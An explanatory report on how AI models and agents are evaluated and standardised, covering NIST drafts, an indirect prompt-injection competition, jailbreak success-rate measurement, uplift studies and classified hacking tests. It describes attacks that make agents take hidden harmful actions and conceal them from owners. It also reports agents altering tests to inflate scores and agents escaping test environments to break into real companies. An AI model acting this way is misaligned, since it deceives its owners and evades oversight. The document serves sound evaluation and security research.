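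Researchers tested 14 frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Agents given the same task under identical conditions often produced different outcomes. They often coped with technical faults but failed when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

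Accuracy alone would not reveal the difference between two agents that each score 70%. The first always completes the same 70 tasks out of 100, so its owner can give the other 30 to somebody else. The second has a 70% chance of completing any task, so its owner never knows when to step in. If its attempts are independent, the second agent has only about a 17% chance of completing a given task five times in a row, but a 99.8% chance of completing it at least once in five attempts. An evaluator could make it look almost perfect by reporting only the latter figure. The network advises evaluators to pick the measure that matches their purpose and to report which one they used.

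The Princeton researchers say NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a compromise between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, which could make an evaluation several times as expensive. Better statistics may limit the cost. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a statistical model that used five trials per task to produce estimates close to those from 80. The Princeton group calls its findings preliminary, and it used a limited set of benchmarks and did not test the models of 2026. Its argument is strongest for agents that act without supervision, since the group notes that 90% accuracy may be acceptable when a person checks the work but not when nobody does.

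The other criticism comes from 18 civil rights and civil society groups led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA). NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes applying the draft to language models that recommend houses to buyers. NFHA looked for racial bias and *steering*, which means directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. It concluded that the most important decisions are made in the first stage, when evaluators choose what to measure. An evaluator who never thinks of steering can miss it even if they follow all the later practices carefully.

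The groups want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and employment to test for two kinds of discrimination. The first, *disparate treatment*, occurs when a model gives different answers to otherwise identical requests from people of different races. The second, *disparate impact*, occurs when a practice that looks neutral produces worse outcomes for one group. The groups also ask for benchmarks designed for each of these fields, separate results for each protected group, monitoring after release, and advice on what to do when an evaluation uncovers harm.

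NFHA's experience supports its request for human checks. Its staff read the raw data and found invented content and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed. NFHA also found that an evaluation can stop working if a provider withdraws the model that does the grading. NFHA does not report how often the models steered buyers, so its letter is better evidence of gaps in the method than of the amount of discrimination. Many of the requests would move NIST from a guideline for one type of test towards separate guidelines for each field.

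### NIST's tests on hidden data

Besides writing advice, NIST has begun to run benchmarks itself. In a road map dated 24 July 2026, NIST (2026) introduced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models that developers submit voluntarily. NIST keeps the test data secret so developers can't train on it. It uses the same data, measures and scoring for every model, and plans to publish the results and their uncertainty on a leaderboard. Unlike ARIA, AITE measures only how well models perform set tasks.

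The first three tasks cover quantum dots (tiny structures that can trap single electrons), genomics data and events in videos. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, all three involve analysing images with large vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. NIST's *FAQs* say any model can enter if it works with the programme's software interface and meets the evaluation criteria.

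Outside organisations can also supply data. A hospital could in principle offer unpublished chest X-rays, with the task of finding pneumonia, and learn how leading models perform on patients like its own. NIST would run the tests, and developers would not see the images.

AITE started with three tests and results from one model. NIST wants to use the first phase to practise working with outside partners, and will accept very few new tests and models until it has done so. It will choose early datasets partly for how easy they are to add. Later phases are supposed to cover more fields and types of data, eventually with hundreds of tests. Starting with image analysis also lets NIST develop its procedures on a fairly narrow class of models before comparing very different ones.

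Hidden data makes leaks less likely, but outsiders cannot read the questions to judge whether they suit the task, and must rely on NIST and the data's owner for that. NIST also warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. For example, a model that leads on quantum dots may be a poor choice for reading chest X-rays. NIST hopes that some generalisation will become possible once it has many more datasets.

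## Security testing of AI agents

Even hidden test data can't adapt as an attacker does. NIST deals with attackers in separate security documents. One provides a common vocabulary for naming attacks on any type of AI. The others, called *overlays*, each select security controls from a common catalogue and adapt them to defend one type of system.

### A common vocabulary

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) is a draft vocabulary by Apostol Vassilev and Maia Hamin of NIST and three outside co-authors. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. NIST published the draft on 9 November 2026 as SP 2400-102 and is taking comments until 18 December.

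The draft sorts attacks by the system's learning method, the life-cycle stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The table describes two attacks in these terms. Its entries are illustrations and don't come from NIST.

| | Doctored X-ray | Malicious email to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method | Supervised learning from X-rays with known diagnoses | Generative model trained mostly on text |
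| Stage | In use at the hospital | In use, when the agent reads its owner's mail |
| Goal | A false diagnosis to support an insurance claim | A payment to the attacker |
| Capability | Can alter an image before the software reads it | Can send an email, but can't change the owner's instructions |
| Knowledge | How the software responded to similar images | The owner's address, and perhaps the names of some suppliers |

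If the clinic employee instead slipped mislabelled X-rays into the training data, the stage and the capability would change, and so would the defence, because the manufacturer would have to check its data sources. A red team that fills in these five rows has written most of a threat model, and a second team can use them to check whether it is testing the same thing.

The vocabulary differs somewhat between types of AI. According to NIST's summary, the 2025 edition listed three classes of attack on predictive AI, which includes the X-ray classifier: *evasion* (altering an input so that the model gets it wrong), poisoning and attacks on privacy. It listed the same three for generative AI and added *misuse* (getting a system to help with something its provider forbids), which doesn't apply to the classifier.

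The new edition concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. According to NIST (2026), the indexes help readers navigate the document and refer to particular attacks precisely. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev said that its index would also help companies build products that check compliance. A buyer could, for example, ask an agent's builder to test for the attacks under six named entries without describing each attack in the contract. The buyer would still have to decide how hard the testers should try and how many successful attacks are too many.

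### Separate defences for each type of system

The overlays draw on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. A *control* is a safeguard, such as limiting a program's permissions or keeping a log of what it does. In *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, NIST described an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with supplementary guidance. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's page, lists five planned overlays:

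- generative AI, such as an assistant based on a large language model
- predictive AI
- single agents
- groups of agents that work together
- controls for AI developers

The first three closely match the chat model, the X-ray classifier and the agent with a mailbox. An overlay for single agents could turn a general control on permissions into a rule that the owner must confirm every payment.

NIST does not seem to have published any of the five overlays yet, even as a full public draft. It released its concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to publish the first draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible for the catalogue's AI overlays, expected a draft for predictive AI that summer and one for agents by early autumn, according to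 Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*. When NIST updated the project's page on 20 October, the page still listed only the concept paper and the January outline.

NIST has made the most progress on controls for predictive AI, such as classifiers, although a successful attack on an agent can do more damage. Predictive AI is older and attacks on it are better understood, so controls for it are probably easier to write. Agent developers can look up the names of attacks in a NIST document, but they can't yet look up the matching controls.

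NIST is also working on agents through its AI Agent Standards Initiative. By March 2026 it had received about 400 replies to a request for information on agent security, and it listed guidelines on the subject as forthcoming. In October it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on identity, authentication and authorisation. These establish which agent is making a request and whether its owner has allowed it to. A bank that checked both could refuse a payment outside the owner's limits even if an email had tricked the agent into requesting it.

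### A competition to hijack agents

Much of the public evidence on attacks against agents comes from a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in late 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and NIST's centre for advanced AI, then called CAISI, helped analyse the results. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people attempted 271,588 attacks on 13 frontier models for a share of $40,000.

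The participants used indirect prompt injection, planting their instructions in something the agent reads while working for its owner, such as an email, a web page or a file. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 had the agent use tools for tasks such as shopping or finance, 15 had it write software, and 8 had it operate a computer through the screen. In one scenario, the owner asks the agent to check for urgent email. The attacker has written one of the messages and must use it to get the agent to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave the notice out of its summary.

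That scenario shows why most attacks had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and give no sign of it in its reply to the owner. An owner who sees a normal summary has little reason to search the agent's logs. A program checked whether the action had happened, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10, where it had to score above 7 to pass. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks and the other nine used only one.

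Gray Swan gave each participant a different set of random names for the models so that they couldn't choose targets by reputation. Participants could see the conversation so far, the exact action they had to trigger and the tools the agent had already used, which is more than an attacker would usually know. But they could plant only one message and couldn't follow it up. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That is reasonable as far as access is concerned, but a more skilled group with the same access might have done better.

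Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%) and beat every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. The other four scenarios belonged to a trial round. Attacks worked more often on agents using tools (4.8%) than on those operating a computer (3.1%) or writing software (2.5%).

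More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation between scores on difficult science questions and resistance to attack, and it could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that comparisons like this could help people choose a model for an agent.

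After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Success rates in this replay ranged from 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL never succeeded against Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. If a standard used a fixed list made up mostly of attacks on weak models, a stronger model might pass easily and still be vulnerable to attacks not on the list.

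The competition had some weaknesses as evidence. A few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes, and participants could choose how much effort to spend on each model. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and those companies and Amazon helped design the scenarios. This involvement may not explain why the OpenAI and Anthropic models did best, since Amazon and Meta were also involved and their models did noticeably worse.

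The 2025 models are also out of date. Gray Swan has held further rounds, most recently in August 2026, according to the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The organisers intended to use new scenarios and the latest models each time. This prevents developers from training on old scenarios, but a model's improvement from one round to the next may partly reflect easier scenarios.

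### When attack success rates are comparable

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts ($1-(1-p)^n$, with $p=0.01$ and $n=100$). A laboratory that allows one attempt per scenario could therefore report a success rate of about 1%, while another that allows 100 attempts and counts the scenario as lost if any of them works could report about 63% for the same agent and attack.

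Knowing the number of attempts isn't always enough to convert one figure into the other. Suppose a second agent has a 2% chance of failing each attempt in half the scenarios and no chance in the rest. Its average failure rate for single attempts is also 1%. But after 100 attempts per scenario, attackers would have succeeded at least once in only about 43% of scenarios, because the agent never fails in half of them.

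Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this kind of mismatch in published research on jailbreaks. In one comparison, a new method had a success rate of 89% against a model, while an established method had 31% against the same model. The new method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each harmful request, and the established method on a single response. A method with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent responses.

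They also repeated harmful requests 50 times each without any jailbreak, using a setting that makes a model's answers more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the five-point gap is approximate, but most of the best method's apparent power may have come from repetition.

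The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate even more than the number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three fairly small models. A translation-based attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge was a program that looked for refusal phrases, but in only 2.7% when it was a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one of the models, the researchers read the 50 final responses and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. The first judge had counted these as successes because they contained no refusal.

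Using the same judge for every system doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate will be

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60% if the judge has a true positive rate of $t=0.76$ and a false positive rate of $f=0.16$ on the first system, but $t=0.90$ and $f=0.30$ on the second. The judge's error rates might differ in this way because the second system gives long, confused answers that look like compliance. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error but not remove the 14-point gap.

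Some of the requests used to measure attack success rates are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had classed as forbidden political activity. They found one clear violation of the provider's policy, seven borderline cases and two requests that were clearly allowed. A model that answered the two allowed requests did not violate the policy, but those answers still raised its attack success rate.

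They conclude that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and the measurements are valid. In medicine, for example, it would be misleading to compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. To prevent a similar mistake, a standard for attack success rates would have to set at least four conditions. The table shows how Gray Swan's competition handled each.

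| Condition | In the competition | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Every attempt counted, including those that participants never submitted for judging | Counting only the 67,634 submissions would raise the overall rate from 3.2% to 12.8% |
| Access | One planted message, with the conversation and the target action visible | An attacker who had to guess these would probably succeed less often |
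| Goal | Usually a specified harmful action, concealed from the owner | Without the need for concealment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate would be about 16% instead of 8.5% |
| Judge | A program for the action and a language model for the reply | Moving the pass mark of 7 would change the number of successes |

A standard for agents that handle payments could reasonably fix all four choices. The same choices wouldn't work for a chat model, where the goal is to obtain a forbidden text and there is no transfer of money for a program to check. Even among agents, a buyer could infer little about hijacked software repairs from the rate of hijacked payments.

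Fixing the number of attempts also makes tests less realistic, since real attackers don't stop at the limit. NIST's centre has built an automated system that improves its attacks by repeated selection, as in evolution, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. According to the centre, ordinary security benchmarks often overstate how well models resist attackers who adapt. A measure of effort might stay useful longer than a success rate, although the result depends on how good the automated attacker is.

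### A proof about fixed safeguards

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that, according to NIST, shows that no finite set of safeguards can work against every adversarial prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics.

Vassilev assumes that a provider has a policy dividing prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and that its safeguards are computer programs. He calls these programs *checkers*. A checker confirms a statement only if the statement is true and has a proof that the checker can verify. In the first version of the argument, prompts can have any length. There are then infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding harmless text. The proof goes as follows:

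1. Choose a number $n$ and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$".
2. There are only finitely many programs of length $n$ or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for at least one of them. A search program could then go through all prompts and proofs in turn until it found a confirmed $x$, and output it.
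4. This search program is short. The only part of it that grows is the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down, or 20 bits for a million. If $n$ is large enough, the program is shorter than $n$ but outputs $x$, which contradicts the statement.

The checker can therefore never confirm some truths about unacceptable prompts. Vassilev concludes that any policy will let some adversarial prompts through. He extends the argument to real models, which accept prompts of limited length, and points out that nobody could test every possible prompt. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about $10^{143}$ possible prompts of 100 characters.

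The theorem is narrower than this conclusion, because the truths that the checker can't confirm are about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can perfectly enforce a policy of blocking every prompt that contains the word "invoice", even though the theorem applies to that filter too. The stronger conclusion also requires Vassilev's premise that useful policies depend on what people mean, and that people can express the same intention in endless ways. That premise is plausible, and the competition gives it some support. Successful attacks against each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

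The conclusion also doesn't apply equally to all three systems. The X-ray classifier accepts no written prompts and has no forbidden knowledge to extract. For the agent, the result is a good reason not to depend on the model's judgement alone. Clever wording has no effect on ordinary software that blocks unconfirmed payments, though the attacker may still persuade the owner to confirm. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend designing defences into the whole system, such as keeping untrusted text away from decisions about what the agent does next.

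The main consequence for standards is that a pass should not be permanent. NIST wants organisations to replace "one and done" security with constant red teaming, regular updates to safeguards, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack works. A certificate could, for instance, name the version tested and the test date, and lapse when the model or the known attacks change substantially.

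Vassilev aims to make attacks cost more than they bring in, and a success rate helps show whether they do. Suppose each malicious email costs five cents and has a 0.5% chance of producing a payment. An attacker needs 200 emails per success on average, at a cost of $10, so a forged invoice for $500 is very profitable. If the builder prevents the agent from paying more than $5 without confirmation, the same attack loses money even if its success rate stays the same.

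### Agents that cheat on tests

A security test also has to establish that the agent still does its job, because an agent that ignored all its mail would resist every malicious email. But an agent can get a good score for its ordinary work without doing it properly. In December 2025 CAISI published research on how models can cheat on agent evaluations. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might alter the test that checks the repair, which would raise its score without showing the skill the evaluators wanted to measure.

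NIST's centre used AI tools to search transcripts for such behaviour so that evaluators could correct their tests. The problem persists in newer models. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported cheating in all its evaluations of models' hacking ability. A standard for testing agents therefore needs rules on what the agent may look up or change during a test. Tests of the X-ray classifier don't need such rules because it can only classify the image.

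### Computer security and harms without an intruder

Overlays, catalogues of attacks and rules on permissions all come from computer security. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming is also part of that field, as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Most AI systems consist of a model inside layers of ordinary software. Attackers use whichever part is weakest, so a red team that attacks only the model or only the software doesn't behave like a real adversary.

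One review covered 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber teams had attacked an AI component. None of the AI teams reported agreeing on the terms of the exercise beforehand or scanning the target for weaknesses, which are usual stages of a cyber exercise. Security specialists have established ways of agreeing what a red team may do and of disclosing flaws to the people who can fix them. They have already extended their work to the internet, cloud services and connected household devices.

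One objection is that AI flaws often can't be fixed. Researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, but they have made little progress in preventing this. Sinha and colleagues reply that computer security also has flaws that can't be fixed. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, so engineers block the known attacks and add other layers of protection. People who think AI is fundamentally different from other software want separate reporting centres and bug bounties for AI flaws, and worry that rules from computer security would hold back a young field.

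A more serious difficulty is that many AI harms involve no intruder. A chat model can encourage a lonely user to depend on it, and the pneumonia classifier can miss more cases after a hospital changes its scanner. Sinha and colleagues accept that AI brings social and psychological risks beyond the usual scope of cyber red teaming, and advise teams to bring in psychologists, chemists or other specialists when they test for them. Such specialists would help with the chat model but would do less for the classifier, whose manufacturer mainly needs X-rays from the new scanner.

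Agents can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Sinha and colleagues considered this a very small risk in 2025. By October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA had written guidance on it, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's restrictions, without instructions from the operator or an attacker. It builds on existing computer security practices, so these are evidently still useful when the agent itself is the source of the problem. But a threat model that starts with the attacker's identity would leave out control incidents.

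The argument for using cyber red teams is strong for an agent with a mailbox, because strangers can email it and money is at stake. The builder should also test how the agent handles an honest but confusing invoice. The agent might pay it twice, and a red team working from a list of attacks would not test for that.

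## Testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities

One worry about frontier models is that they will help users who want to make a weapon, break into a hospital's network or hurt people in some other way. Evaluators usually test for each of these dangers separately. In October 2026, for example, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with NIST's centre for advanced AI.

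In August 2024 the centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST drew on the centre's experience of testing models with developers when it wrote its draft guideline on benchmarks.

Uplift studies are designed to measure how much more a person can do with the model than without it, which a benchmark score doesn't show.

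### How an uplift study works

In most uplift studies, researchers assign volunteers at random to work on the same task with or without a model. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in skill and motivation. If the people with the model do better by more than luck would explain, the model is probably the reason. Medical researchers use the same design, called a *randomised controlled trial*, to test drugs.

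NIST published its draft guideline on uplift, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026. Until then, evaluators had few common rules for uplift trials, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). That paper offers 33 guidelines, mostly adapted from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering, as a possible basis for a standard.

Researchers have to start with a precise question, but they don't agree on what "uplift" means. The RAND Corporation defines it as any improvement in human performance from access to AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has used the word for help that AI could give bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the gain from one version of a model to the next, measured without human participants. Two reports of "low uplift" may therefore describe different measurements. A precise question might be, "How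 much more often do people without scientific training succeed in growing a pure culture of harmless yeast when they can use this model and the internet than when they can use only the internet?"

The participants should resemble the people in the threat model. A chat model might bring a beginner up to the level of a student but teach a professional biologist nothing, or it might supply the one detail that the professional lacked. A study of beginners can't show how much the model would help professionals. People who use AI every day may also get more out of a model than people who have never tried one. A volunteer who gets the same fee for success and failure may give up sooner than a determined criminal.

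The comparison group is the biggest problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, explains that this group usually has ordinary internet access. But search engines now include AI, and some of the pages they find are AI-generated. Participants can also use a commercial chat model at home or talk to someone in the other group. All of this helps the comparison group, so the study will tend to underestimate the uplift.

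Some people won't join a comparison group. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed experienced software developers down by about 20%. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a second experiment, begun that August, many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so the remaining volunteers would make the tools look less useful than they are. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up.

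One solution is to give every participant a model. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and had eight working hours to make a model-training program run faster. With Fable 5, they took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

This design measures something different, however. Suppose that 20% of beginners succeed at a task with the internet alone, 30% with last year's model and 36% with the new one. The new model's uplift is 16 percentage points over the internet but only 6 over last year's model. If developers always compare a model with its predecessor, a series of small increases can add up to a large one that no single study reports. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that many current capability thresholds don't specify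 whether the people in the comparison have AI.

Researchers next need a task. They can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a *proxy task*, a harmless one that requires similar skills. Experts in the field have to choose it, because they know which steps people usually fail at when they attempt the dangerous task. If contamination ruins most attempts, growing yeast in a real laboratory may be a fair proxy. A written quiz about yeast wouldn't test the difficult part, because someone who can describe sterile technique may still contaminate every dish.

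Testers also need experts to define and judge success. A model can help people write longer and more fluent plans that contain the same mistakes, and a grader who isn't a biologist may give those plans higher marks. Speed is easy to measure but may be a poor measure of skill. For the yeast task, a biologist could examine each dish without knowing which group it came from, and record whether the culture is pure.

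Finally, the report has to include enough detail for outsiders to judge the result. It should name the exact version of the model, because developers sometimes update models during a study. It should also describe the prompts and settings, how the researchers checked that the comparison group followed the rules, and how many people dropped out. For a dangerous subject, it should also state whether the model's refusals were active, because a test without refusals shows roughly what a user could get after a successful jailbreak, while a test with them is closer to ordinary use.

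### A study with 100 people

Suppose researchers run the yeast study with 100 beginners, 50 in each group. Without the model 10 of the 50 succeed, and with it 18 of the 50 do. The success rates are 20% and 36%, so the estimated uplift is 16 percentage points. Its 95% interval is

$$0.16 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times 0.80}{50}+\frac{0.36\times 0.64}{50}} \approx 0.16 \pm 0.173,$$

or from about −1 to +33 points. The study can't rule out that the model makes no difference. It also can't rule out that the model raises the success rate by a third of all users, which would be alarming if the proxy is a good one.

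If the true uplift is 16 points, a study with 50 people per group will find a statistically significant difference only about 44% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 120 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter threshold for new causal claims, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, and meeting it 80% of the time would take about 200 people per group. Supervising 400 beginners in a laboratory is expensive, and the developer may have replaced the model before they all finish.

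*STREAM (ChemBio)* provisionally recommends that reports state what a small study lacks the statistical power to show. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and rejects formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies. Its researchers tested a laboratory protocol with volunteers and concluded that a rich description of how people used the AI would be more valuable than a yes-or-no answer. They argued that regulators and designers did not yet face a "go/no-go" decision that required such an answer.

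They are right that describing how a model helped people is useful to its developer. If eight beginners succeeded because the model recognised mould in photographs of their dishes, the developer knows which ability to restrict in a more dangerous setting. But a description can't establish whether uplift has crossed a threshold, which some officials now have to decide.

### Why hazards need separate tests

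A result from the yeast study would provide very little evidence about whether the same model can help someone break into a computer network. The table compares tests for the two hazards, and its entries are illustrative.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| What the user has to do | Obtain materials and handle them correctly | Work at a computer, or let an agent do it |
| What the model contributes | Mostly advice | Advice, or the attack itself |
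| A suitable test | Beginners work with a harmless organism in a laboratory | An agent attacks a practice network |
| Who judges success | Biologists who examine the results | A program that checks whether the agent reached a protected file |
| Main danger of the test | Participants learn skills that they could misuse | The agent attacks a real network |

Training a model on a lot of computer code may greatly improve its hacking without making it any better at recognising a contaminated laboratory dish. The obstacles outside the model also differ. An attacker with a capable AI agent may need only an internet connection, while someone with a perfect laboratory protocol still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A five-point uplift could therefore matter a lot for one hazard and hardly at all for another.

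Results for different hazards are somewhat related, because a model that plans better and reads technical papers more accurately will probably become more useful for several kinds of harm at once. A sudden improvement in hacking is a good reason to repeat the biology tests, but hacking results can't replace them.

A standard could use the same rules on random assignment, comparison groups and uncertainty for every hazard, but the proxy task, the experts and the threshold would have to be specific to each one. Such a standard would also be pointless for many kinds of AI, including the X-ray classifier, which is partly why the Frontier Model Forum wanted separate guidance on advanced models.

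### The classified tests of hacking ability

The United States government has written tests for one hazard, hacking, and has kept them secret. President Trump ordered the tests on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the testing framework by its deadline at the start of August. Participation is voluntary for developers. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests, and that OpenAI and Google were reportedly invited too.

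The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how the order works. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark of advanced hacking ability. A model that reaches the benchmark's classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the model is first released to "trusted partners". These partners, which include companies that run critical infrastructure, get the model early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it.

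This is the kind of go/no-go decision that the biology researchers thought nobody had to make, although it concerns a different hazard. It also depends on a real threshold, which nearly everything NIST has written about testing lacks. But outsiders don't know where the threshold is, what tasks the models have to perform or how many attempts they get. The order does not publicly define a covered frontier model, and the government has not published criteria for trusted partners. When the White House announced that the framework was complete, an official did not immediately explain which measures the government would use or how it would report the results.

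Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get it. In September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out almost all the content. The pages showed that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions. The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month, but the White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

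### Secrecy and public criteria

There are serious security reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer who knew what the government looks for could train a model to do badly on the listed tasks while leaving its other hacking skills intact, or could keep each release just below a published threshold. The tasks might also contain working attack methods that the NSA doesn't want criminals to have.

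Jake Taylor, who set up NIST's centre for advanced AI and now runs Axiomatic AI, rejects the argument about evasion. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) points out that the algorithms that protect federal computer systems are public, and that people trust them because NIST developed the latest ones in the open. He wants NIST to publish a set of frontier-model tests alongside the classified ones, starting with biodefence, child safety and the origin of synthetic content. Government agencies could then require suppliers to show which limits they had checked, how, and with how much uncertainty.

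The comparison with cryptography supports publishing how a test works but not the individual tasks. An encryption algorithm can safely be public because each user has a secret key, and anyone who loses a key can replace it. In a test of hacking ability, the individual tasks are more like the key. The government could keep them secret, replace them regularly and still publish the kinds of task, the number of attempts, the scoring and perhaps the threshold. NIST already keeps the test data secret in its AITE programme.

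The Federation of American Scientists proposes a remedy that would require publishing less. Government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would check the classified tests. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, which contain no information about how to hack systems.

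Outside assessors would add time and cost, but they could catch technical errors that the NSA might miss when it checks its own standard. They would do less to address the concern of Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, who argues that criteria known only to a few powerful people invite corruption and abuse as well as mistakes. If the criteria were public, a company that didn't become a trusted partner could at least challenge the decision. The argument for publishing the criteria seems much stronger than the argument for publishing the tasks.

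Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested that the leading laboratories fund a standards body that would test their models up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this would leave the companies in control of testing their own models. But the body would need access and technical staff, and Taylor himself says NIST's original team had too little money and access to work inside the laboratories.

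### Tests that reached real companies

The developers' own hacking tests caused damage in the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment through a security loophole and got into Hugging Face's internal systems. Taylor reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to the test. Meta's model also hacked another company during testing.

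Those tests did measure hacking ability, since an agent that breaks into a company plainly has some. But the companies had not agreed to be targets. Tests like these could still meet a standard that specifies only the task, the number of attempts and the scoring.

In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents, in the guidance that defines control incidents. They apply mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Several of them could go almost directly into a standard for hacking tests:

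- Give the agent only the access it needs, and tell it clearly where the task ends.
- Allow connections only to approved addresses where possible, and monitor any necessary traffic.
- Expect the agent to find and exploit mistakes in the test environment.
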